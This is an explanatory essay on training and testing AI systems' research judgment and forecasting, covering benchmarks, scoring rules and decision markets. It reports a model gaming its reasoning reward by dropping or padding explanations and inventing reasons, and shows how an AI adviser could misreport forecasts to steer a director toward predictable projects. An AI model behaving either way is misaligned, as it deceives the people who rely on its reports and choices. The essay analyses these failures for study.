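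This result isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.4's 81.6% on Tong and colleagues' pairs, because the tasks are very different. *TastyBench* hid the papers' results and compared only papers on a single narrow topic, all with at least 20 citations. Tong and colleagues' main test required one paper to have at least twice as many citations as the other. Choosing between two decent proposals in the same area is closer to the *TastyBench* task, so high accuracy on published abstracts may be weak evidence of how well a judge would make that choice.

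Still, 38 papers is a very small sample. Two unrelated rankings of 38 papers would have a correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3 in 95% of cases, so the test could easily miss a modest ability. The team also had no human baseline. Researchers might have done just as badly, especially if citation rates depended mainly on the authors' fame or computing budget, which the team names as confounders.

### Judges that approve too much

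Citations and tiers both reward popularity in some form. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a proposed experiment could test its hypothesis at all. Its labels come from ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. Ho, Liu and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions and kept 1,099 on which the reviewers largely agreed, 641 with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results.

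Twelve models judged whether these proposals were sound. On average, they approved 91.8% of the sound ones and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, average approval fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals and 36.2% for sound ones. The stricter prompt made the models reject more proposals, but on average it didn't make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The gap between the two approval rates, which measures that ability, hardly changed, going from 17.8 to 16.3 percentage points.

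The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's gap grew from 25 to 39 points under the stricter prompt. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 39 points with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the stricter one, and identical verdicts are useless for training.

Since the reviewers had read the full papers, some may have marked a paper down for disappointing results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers called unsound, close to the 65.3% measured with the original labels for the same proposals. Letting a model consult the literature didn't solve the problem either.

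The models can notice a blatant flaw. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that their experiments didn't match their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Newer models may do better on subtle flaws, but the study shows why a trainer should test a judge on proposals known to be bad before using its verdicts as a reward.

### Fashion and novelty

Even a judge that predicted citations perfectly would share their flaws as a measure of quality. Researchers cite papers for many reasons besides quality, including to criticise them, and a paper on a crowded topic has more potential citers. Pairing papers within a subfield only partly corrects these problems, because some of its topics can be much more fashionable than others. The idea generator started only from highly cited papers, so it also learned to propose follow-ups to already popular work.

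Publication standards change over time, as do research topics. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers, while the same model trained on recent data scored 58.3%. The model trained on older papers assigned the top tier about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals becoming more selective.

The most serious concern for research taste is a bias against novelty. In *Research Policy* in 2017, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan reported on papers published in 2001. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to more distant combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run. But they were less likely to be highly cited in their first three years and tended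 to appear in journals with lower citation averages.

A judge trained on early citations or journal tier could therefore learn to give low scores to the kind of paper that eventually matters most. Tong and colleagues' 2025 test would not reveal this, because all of its papers were less than two years old. The bias should be weaker for the older papers in their training data, which have had time to catch up in citations.

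The evidence on acceptance is less one-sided. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2022 that 49 journals were more likely to accept manuscripts with unusual combinations of references. Their data included rejected manuscripts, which a list of published papers leaves out. Journals may welcome moderate novelty while the most unusual work still ends up in less prestigious journals. A reference list is also only a rough guide to how new an idea is.

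### The missing failures

Publication records contain very few failed projects. If a team tries an idea for two years and gives up, there is usually no paper and so no label. A judge trained on papers learns how much attention an idea receives if it works well enough to write up, but the director also needs to know how likely the idea is to work that well.

Suppose project A has a 10% chance of working and would then receive 200 citations, while project B has an 80% chance and would receive 50. If failed projects go unpublished and receive no citations, A's expected total is 20 citations and B's is 40. But the published papers average 200 citations for projects like A and 50 for projects like B, so a judge trained only on those papers would rate A higher. This bias favours ambitious ideas, whereas early citations and journal tiers may be biased against novel ones. There is no reason to expect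 the two biases to cancel out.

ICLR's public records help a little because they include rejected submissions, but those are still finished papers. A funder's own files are more informative because they include projects it funded that never produced anything. Adding these to the training data would let a judge learn which kinds of proposal tend to fail, at least among those the funder chose to support.

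Gong and colleagues suggest that their approach might also work for grants and venture capital, where gatekeepers have left long records of their choices, but they have not tested this. A record of which companies investors backed would be large and quick to use. A model trained on it would learn what investors like to fund, but it would need the companies' later results to learn whether the investors were right.

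## Experiment results and hindsight as labels

An experiment shows whether an idea worked, not just whether investors or journals backed it. In machine learning, the results often arrive within days. A trainer can therefore ask which of two ideas scored higher when somebody tried both, rather than whether the research was important, which may take decades to settle.

The director could use a model that predicted experiment results well to judge how seriously to take the concern that project A's method will fail on larger samples, but its predictions wouldn't settle whether A's treatment is worth more than B's tool.

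### Picking the winner of a published comparison

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for the narrower question. Each item gives a research goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training, and two methods for reaching it. The label is the method that won on more of the standard tests, with at least three tests per pair and no ties. Both methods' results come from the same paper, because different papers may use different settings or prepare data differently.

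Their system searches earlier papers for relevant evidence and passes summaries to a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on 6,000 past pairs. On 1,585 new pairs, the system picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no fine-tuning.

Wen and colleagues took several steps to keep the answers from leaking. Every test pair includes an idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and the search tool could retrieve only papers from before that date. The idea descriptions left out the results. Students also checked the test set by hand and found 11% of labels wrong in the first round and 2.5% in the last.

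Wen and colleagues, like Tong and colleagues, counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both orders. Independent guesses would score 25% under this rule, so the 52% that Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing is hard to interpret. A model that gave consistent answers on 70% of pairs and was right about three-quarters of those would also score 52%. Some of the improvement to 77% may therefore come from training the model to ignore the order.

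Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, also predicted 45 of the pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers on each topic, chosen after the results were in, were right on a combined 27 (60%).

With 45 pairs, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the system's lead could be due to chance. The evidence that the researchers found the task very hard is stronger. They agreed with the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time, but random votes would do so 69% of the time, because each vote is counted in the majority it is compared with.

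### Published comparisons favour winners

Authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the older ones they compare it with. A model might therefore score well by recognising which method a paper's authors were promoting. This skill wouldn't help a director whose proposals are all new.

Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. The system's accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea made little difference. They then had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. It seems to use some surface features without depending on them.

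A small test on unpublished work avoids the publication filter. In an earlier study, researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 new ideas for prompting language models. Comparing each idea with its baseline and dropping ties left 33 pairs, and the system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often the new idea won, so a simple rule such as "new ideas usually lose" might have done just as well.

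### Small models and single benchmarks

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) compares pairs of research ideas and bases each label on a single benchmark, because a majority vote across several can hide that an idea suits some problems and not others. The 11,488 pairs come from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked published methods by their scores. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, in two main ways. One taught the model to give only the answer. The other used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason in writing first, with a reward of 3 points for picking the right winner and a penalty of 3 for picking the wrong one.

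All the figures below also require the right answer in both orders.

| Model | Main test (869 pairs) | Other fields, papers from 2024 on (705 pairs) | The 2025 benchmark's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason (best version on other fields) | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
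| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

The training data and the main test share no ideas, and people checked that the descriptions contained no results. But Mule and colleagues didn't split the ideas by date, so the model trained on ideas as recent as those in the test. Their 77.1% is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than the 77% on the 2025 benchmark.

The small model and GPT-5 both scored lower on other fields, where the test includes near-ties that the main test excludes. The small model's lower score is therefore not enough to conclude that its training failed to transfer. But its 16-point lead over GPT-5 almost disappeared, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to the kind of leaderboard it trained on.

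Leaderboards also bring confounding back. Their entries come from different papers, so a method may rank higher because its authors used a larger model. Newer entries also tend to win, and all but one of the trained models were strongly biased towards newer ideas on the most lopsided pairs.

The written reasoning was easy to game. One version of the model stopped giving reasons but still received the small reward for correct formatting. When the team penalised short answers, the model repeated the same three or four sentences. In another version, the reasons shrank to claims like one idea being "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates. The reward depended on picking the winner and following the format, so the model had little incentive to explain its choice honestly.

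### Predicting the size of an improvement

A trainer can avoid the publication filter by running new experiments and keeping the failures. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight past Kaggle competitions, on tasks such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working solutions. For half of these, the models were told to propose a plausible change that would make the score worse. Five leading models then predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change. They could not have memorised the results, which were new, but they may have been trained on discussions of the competitions.

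| Model | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Right direction | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

These figures cover the 269 ideas with usable results. An $R^2$ of 0 means that the predictions have no linear relationship with the results, and 1 means a perfect one. The last column estimates the gain over an average idea from running the model's top choice, as a fraction of the gain from running the best idea. This estimate equals $\sqrt{R^2}$ and assumes that results and predictions follow a bell curve.

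Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that was supposed to lower the score, and Opus 5.5 predicted that it would, but the score improved by one standard deviation.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But this is normal for any forecaster with incomplete information, because the largest changes usually include some surprise. Someone choosing experiments needs to know how large the real change is when the model predicts a given gain. The published fit implies that a predicted gain of one standard deviation corresponds to a real gain of about $0.49/0.61\approx0.8$, where 0.61 is the slope of Opus 5.5's predictions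 against the results. By that measure, its predicted gains are slightly too large.

Each experiment ran only once, so the study can't show how much of the unexplained variation is noise. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the noise in a different set of 1,173 experiments by repeating 24 of them nine times each. Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an error of 0.608 on their measure, while even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The trend across models has closed about half of that gap.

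Past results considerably improve a language model's predictions about new experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. They measured the correlation between Claude Opus 5's ranking of untried changes and the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Showing the model earlier results from the same research setting raised the average correlation across five settings from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, results from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73, even after the team removed near-copies of the test experiments.

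Predictions based on such records can also be wrong. Changes to an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, had mostly helped in other settings. A simple statistical method that copied the results of similar experiments therefore predicted that one such change would improve a system called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used a good optimizer, and the change made it worse. Claude predicted the decline almost exactly without any records.

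### A higher score is not importance

All these labels measure performance on a test that someone else chose. A method that raises accuracy from 91.0% to 91.2% on three tests ranks above one that scores slightly lower but explains why the whole family of methods works. Copernicus's sun-centered model would also have lost such a comparison in 1550, even though it was closer to the truth than the accepted one.

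A reward based on these labels could also favour small, safe improvements, because a majority vote depends on the number of wins, not their size. Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict the size of the gain, which fixes part of this, but a large gain may still be on an unimportant test. The labels are therefore much better suited to choosing between two methods for the same problem than to choosing between two problems.

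### Anthropic's next-step test

Many research decisions don't end in a benchmark score. A researcher whose training run keeps crashing must choose what to check next, and may learn only hours later whether the choice was good. A trainer can use hindsight by asking a judge who knows how the work turned out to compare the choices.

Anthropic used hindsight to grade proposed next steps in its own researchers' sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments where a researcher chose a direction that took the session off course before it recovered. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, better than the researcher's 51% of the time.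 For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that neither percentage is a fair comparison with people, because it deliberately chose moments where the researcher could have done better.

A model can look far better or far worse than an equally good researcher, depending on which moments someone selects for comparison. Suppose each independently picks a good step 70% of the time, and a judge splits ties evenly. The model would win 85% of comparisons on moments where the researcher picked badly, but only 35% where the researcher picked well.

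In 127 other moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, reported in a footnote, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that rate applied to Mythos Preview and every moment were either a detour or a strong move, detours would have to make up more than two-thirds of all moments for Mythos Preview to beat researchers overall.

Anthropic included these moments to check the judge for bias, and they show that it doesn't always prefer a Claude model's suggestion. But they don't rule out outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result. The judge could see that the researcher's choice went wrong in the detours and worked out in the control set, which could explain part of the gap between 64% and 20%.

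### When hindsight rewards luck

Suppose 700 of 1,000 crashes come from faulty data and 300 from an obscure setting. A sensible researcher investigating one crash checks the data first. If the setting turns out to be the cause, a judge who knows this may prefer a model that guessed the setting, even though that was the worse guess given what was known at the time.

Over all 1,000 crashes this would do little harm, because checking the data first would succeed 700 times and training would favour it. But a trainer who used only detours would keep just the 300 cases where checking the data failed, and the model would learn to check the setting first, which is wrong in 70% of all crashes. Training on hindsight rewards therefore needs to include ordinary and successful decisions in their natural proportions, even if detours make a more interesting test.

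A trainer could also tell the judge to consider only what the researcher knew at the time, although outcome bias may remain. The AI judges that Fan and colleagues used to learn researchers' tastes also knew each project's outcome, so outcome bias may have affected them too.

### Running the path not taken

In Anthropic's test, nobody ran the steps that the models suggested, so the judge had to compare a real choice, whose consequences were visible, with a suggestion whose consequences it could only predict. The suggested step might have caused a longer detour than the real choice did.

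In computer-based research, a trainer can often try two alternative steps from the same starting point by restoring the files to an earlier state. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, come close to this with an agent that works on 20 machine learning tasks. At each step the agent writes 15 candidate programs, and a language model picks one to run. To find out how much a better choice could help, they also ran every candidate and kept the one that scored best on validation data, which is set aside for choosing between programs.

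On a scale where 1 is the best published result, picking at random scored 0.684 and always taking the best candidate scored 0.748. The language model's picks scored 0.711, or 0.729 if it could run small pilot experiments first. It achieved about 42% of the possible improvement over random picking without pilots and 70% with them. The comparison with the best candidate requires up to 15 full runs for each decision.

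Running every candidate still doesn't show where each would eventually lead. For development, Foster and colleagues used labels from earlier searches, crediting each candidate with the best score among all the later versions built on it. This rewards ideas that start poorly but can improve. They acknowledge, though, that the original searches spent more effort on candidates with good early scores, so the others had less chance to improve.

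### From next steps to whole problems

Anthropic argues that day-to-day research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next and that most AI progress is incremental, so a model that keeps improving at these decisions may eventually run an investigation itself. It also suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire.

Choosing a good problem also requires estimating whether anyone can solve it, and predicting experiment results is practice at making that estimate. Wang and colleagues found transfer between research settings, which suggests that some of this skill is general, but their cross-setting test covered only the initial training of small language models.

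However, nearly all of these tests supply the problem, and most also supply the measure of success, which someone choosing a research problem usually has to decide as well. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the measure from Claude Opus 5 on four of their tasks. Its efficiency relative to the experts, who had the measure, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

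In the same study, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens this result as evidence against the models. Forty hours of computing on a fixed task may leave little room for invention.

So skill at judging next steps is fairly good evidence that a model can judge whether an approach will work over days or weeks. It is weak evidence that the model can judge prospects over five years, and weaker still that it can judge whether a solution would matter. Suppose the director is choosing between two projects, and a model correctly estimates that A has a 10% chance of success and B has an 80% chance. The estimates are useful, but A is still the better choice if its success would be worth more than eight times as much as B's. The model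 has learned nothing about the relative value of the two successes from experiments that compare scores.

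## Forecasts that resolve, and forecasts about options not taken

Much of the difference between project A and project B will depend on events outside any experiment. A regulator may or may not approve A's treatment, and a rival laboratory may release a tool like B's first. People and AI systems can forecast these events, and a trainer can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, although nobody can rerun the events from a saved file.

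### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

$$(p-y)^2$$

and lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the forecaster really believes the probability is $q$, the score she should expect from reporting $p$ is

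$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

Her report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when $p=q$, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A reward for merely being on the right side of 50% doesn't have this property, because a forecaster who believes 80% would lose nothing by saying 99%.

A trainer can use the Brier score as a reward by negating it. A common alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but its penalty for misplaced certainty has no limit, so trainers usually keep forecasts between about 0.1% and 99.9%.

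*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of past events for training and testing forecasters, uses a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all the possible answers to a question. Giving two answers 50% each scores 0.5 on this version and 0.25 on the ordinary one, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

### Questions from old news

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on past events. They took news articles published up to a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions from them about events that would resolve later. The forecasting model read only news from before that date and gave a probability. A separate language model, which didn't see the forecast, then read later news and recorded whether the event had happened. The team discarded questions that this second model couldn't answer with high confidence.

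The questions were about events days or weeks ahead, but the answers already existed, so training didn't have to wait for them. The model made four forecasts for each of 5,120 questions. The trainer computed each forecast's log score and compared it with the average score of the four, as in the basic update.

On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. An untrained model about seven times larger scored 0.211. Training also reduced the model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from 0.218 to 0.104.

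The starting point was poor, though, since always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Some of the improvement may also come from learning that most events people ask about don't happen. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind this work, later used the same procedure to build a larger dataset, in which only 28.5% of the test events happened. A forecaster who said 28.5% every time would score 0.204 on it.

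Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used that larger dataset to compare five proper scoring rules as rewards. Training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. The model improved less at telling which events would happen. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, it rated the first as more likely 72.5% of the time before training and 75.1% after. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better-calibrated probabilities.

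In theory, all five scoring rules reward honest forecasts equally, but they produced somewhat different forecasters. Training with the log score gave a calibration error of 0.043, while a rule that puts most of its weight on errors near 50% gave 0.095, not much better than the untrained model's 0.110. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

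### Rewards that arrive the next day

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an AI agent to forecast events that have not happened yet. Each day, the system collects about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. At 8:00 in the evening, the agent searches the web and gives a probability for each question, and the system stores everything the agent did. At 8:30 the following evening, a program looks up the answers, adds the reward (the negative Brier score) to the stored records, and updates the agent's model.

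The outcome can't leak, because nobody knows it when the agent answers. But over five days of observation, about 36% of questions had no available answer when the team looked them up, and the team discarded them. If postponed or slowly reported events differ from the rest, the model learns from a skewed sample.

After eight days of training, three small open models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration on a common set of 500 questions. They also improved on question formats not used in training. However, the agents could read prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a substantial advantage. An agent could earn good rewards by copying the market's price, but that would be little help with project A because few research proposals have prediction markets.

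An event that takes months to resolve can be used to score several forecasts. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, using only the news available by each date, which gave 3,965 forecasts to score. Training on these forecasts lowered the model's multiclass Brier score on new events from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on one date per event. The extra forecasts are not independent labels, because one surprising outcome affects the score of every forecast about that event. Prediction-market prices were still more accurate than the trained model.

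Ye and colleagues also tested what the model had learned by giving the articles found by the trained and untrained models to several readers, including both models. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. Using the trained model as the reader improved it by about 0.06, whichever model's articles it read. Even with no articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.035, so over half of its advantage as a reader may come from general habits, such as better estimates of how often things happen.

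### The drift towards 0% and 100%

Training on outcomes can also make a model's forecasts far too overconfident. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With a standard training method, 39.3% of its forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, it gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron.

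GRPO adds a step to the basic update, dividing by the standard deviation of a question's scores after subtracting their average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division undermines the incentive to report honestly.

When an event has an 80% chance and a model's forecasts cluster around 80%, raising a forecast by one percentage point improves its Brier score by about 0.004 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.016 if it doesn't. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the two effects cancel on average and the forecasts stay near 80%. But the scores are also four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing the scores by their spread therefore makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. The upward pushes are still four times as frequent, so the forecasts climb towards 100%. Likewise, forecasts for events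 with less than a 50% chance fall towards 0%.

In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial data, the forecasts ended up at 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed. They also trained a small language model to predict the results of real biological experiments in which researchers altered one gene and measured the effect on others. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The share of predictions on the right side of 50% hardly changed, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

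Removing the division from the Polymarket training cut the share of extreme forecasts from 39.3% to 7.9%, although some answers then switched to Chinese or gibberish. Turtel and colleagues also used each question only once, in date order, because a model that sees a question again after learning its outcome can memorise the answer.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests training on market prices when there are few similar events to learn from. A price of 70% is a less noisy label than a single yes-or-no outcome, but a model trained only on prices would have difficulty beating the market. Most strategic decisions have few similar events and no market price.

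### Testing forecasters on the past

Researchers can also test a forecaster on past questions while hiding everything published after the question date, a method called pastcasting. It gives results immediately, but the answers can leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main ways this happens. The model may read later information, for instance in a misdated article, or its training data may already contain the outcome.

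The choice of questions can leak answers too. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, including some about whether an event will happen before December. Those questions could only have resolved by June if the event had already happened or become impossible, so a model could learn to answer yes to most of them. To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues restricted their Polymarket test to questions originally due to close by the time they collected the data.

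*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pastcasting test called BTF-2, with 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year and about 10,000 saved web pages for each. Agents can search only the saved pages, but Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, still seemed to use knowledge of later events. A pastcasting test therefore becomes unreliable as new models are trained on more recent data, and a trainer who wants to use the newest model has only a few months of questions whose answers it could not have learned in training. Lee and colleagues point out that older models leave more questions usable but are worse forecasters.

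### Is the best agent better at research or at judgment?

Liptay and colleagues ran four models on BTF-2 in two ways. In one, each model did its own research. In the other, all four received the same research summaries and could not search further. The table shows their Brier scores.

| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
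| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it did its own research but fell behind Gemini when both were given the same research. This suggests that its advantage came from finding better information. But with a more detailed prompt, Gemini scored 0.129 using the supplied research, about as well as Opus did using its own.

Research and judgment are also hard to separate. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. Opus searched for bill numbers and procedure 17 times but never for COP30, the UN climate conference that Brazil was about to host. It gave the bill a 30% chance, and the house passed it 12 days before the conference opened. Opus had not looked for reasons the government might want the bill just then, so its poor search was partly a failure of judgment.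 In a second run it found the connection to COP30, but its forecast was still only 35%.

Human forecasting experts reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Many of these errors involved misjudging what political or business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they said. Most of the 130 forecasts were sound, because a good forecast can get a bad score when something unlikely happens.

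### What "if she funds A" means

A forecaster who predicts public events well could still be of limited help to the director. She needs forecasts of what will happen if she funds A and what will happen if she funds B. Liptay and colleagues leave such conditional questions to future work and expect them to be harder and more useful for strategy.

The phrase "if she funds A" could refer to the cases where she chooses A, or to what would happen if she funded A regardless of the circumstances. In the earlier example where funding conditions influenced her choice, A succeeded in 52% of the cases where she chose it and B in 28%, although the choice made no difference to the outcome. A forecaster who doesn't know the conditions and wants the best Brier score should report those percentages. The forecasts would be honest and well calibrated, but they would make A look much better than B.

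### Forecasts about the rejected option

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using decision markets to compare options. In the simplest version, traders bet in one market on whether project A will succeed and in another on whether project B will. The director funds the project with the higher price, and the organiser refunds all bets on the other project.

No outcome tests the forecast about the rejected project, so a forecaster can get a better score by lying about it. Suppose a forecaster knows that A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 10% chance. The director will fund whichever project gets the higher forecast and will score only that forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the director funds A, and the expected Brier score is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. If the forecaster says 5% for A and 10% for B, the director funds B, and the expected score is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, which is better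 because lower Brier scores are better. The lie improves the score because B's result is easier to predict, but it leads the director to fund a project with a 90% chance of failing.

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that when the director picks the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically, as the Brier score does, gives a single forecaster good incentives. They constructed a different rule that works for one forecaster, but found that in a market with several traders, a trader can always gain by exaggerating the chances of an inferior option.

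An AI adviser can exploit this without understanding it. Training that rewards only the forecast for the chosen project will reinforce whatever reports lead the director to choose predictable projects.

### Choosing at random, and what it costs

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The director must give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide the score of the chosen option's forecast by the probability that option had of being chosen. For example, she could give the project with the better forecast a 0.95 probability of being funded and the other project 0.05. If the draw selects the second project, its forecast's score is divided by 0.05, which multiplies it by 20.

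Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability of choosing option $a$, and let $S_a$ be the expected score of the forecast about it. The expected total is then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{S_a}{\pi(a)}=\sum_a S_a$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing the choice and does best by being honest about both projects. In the example, honest forecasts have an expected total of $0.24+0.09=0.33$. Forecasting 5% for A raises the total to about 0.63, which is worse.

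The weighting also removes confounding, even if the director uses private information to set the probabilities, as long as she records them and draws at random. Suppose that in the funding example she had chosen A at random, with probability 0.8 in good conditions and 0.2 in bad ones. Weighting A's results by the inverses of these probabilities, 1.25 and 5, would give a success rate of 40%, the same as B's.

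But in one of every 20 decisions, she would have to fund the project she thinks is worse. If that project is worth \$10 million less on average, the policy costs \$500,000 per decision. She also has to follow the draw when it picks the worse project, because forecasters who expect her to ignore it would again have an incentive to lie. The policy can't be used for decisions such as whether to go to war, because no government would accept a 5% chance of starting a war to improve its forecasts.

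The weighted score is also noisy. A forecast of 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25. If the director funds that project with probability 0.05, the weighted score is 5 one time in 20 and zero otherwise. Its average is still 0.25, but its standard deviation is 1.09. A funder that makes 20 such decisions a year would try a rejected option about once a year. If ten rejected options shared the 5% equally, the funder would try each one about once every ten years, and its score would get a weight of 200.

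### Can conditional markets guide decisions without random choices?

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight argues that conditional markets don't show what a decision would cause. Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by such markets. In the essay's example, a company board uses two of them to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. The share price that traders expect after a dismissal depends partly on the circumstances in which the board would dismiss someone.

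Hanson has replied to versions of this argument on his blog. He maintains that the bias arises mainly when the decision makers know something the traders don't. Organisers can reduce it by letting insiders trade and by making a small share of decisions at random.

Dynomight argues that the problem can remain even when prices alone determine the decision. Suppose A is known to have a 60% chance of success. B is equally likely to be sound, with an 80% chance of success, or flawed, with a 20% chance, so its overall chance is 50%. A report that reveals which it is may come out before the director decides. She will fund B only if the report is favourable, and otherwise the organiser will cancel all bets on B. Bets on B therefore count only if B has an 80% chance, so a contract that pays \$1 if B succeeds is worth 80 cents today. B's price is higher than A's, even though A is the better choice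 on present evidence.

In this example, the director can avoid the error by ignoring early prices. If there is still no report when she is about to decide, anyone who pays 80 cents for B and causes her to fund it will lose 30 cents on average. This supports Hanson's view when everyone has the same information and knows when the decision will come. It is less reassuring for research and business strategy, where directors often act on private conversations and some traders know much more than others. Random choice works in those cases too, but the director will sometimes fund the worse option.

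### From short questions to long ones

The training studies used questions that resolved within days, weeks or a few months, but the director's question will take five years to resolve. Training on many short questions might still teach a model habits that help with long ones, such as checking how often similar things have happened.

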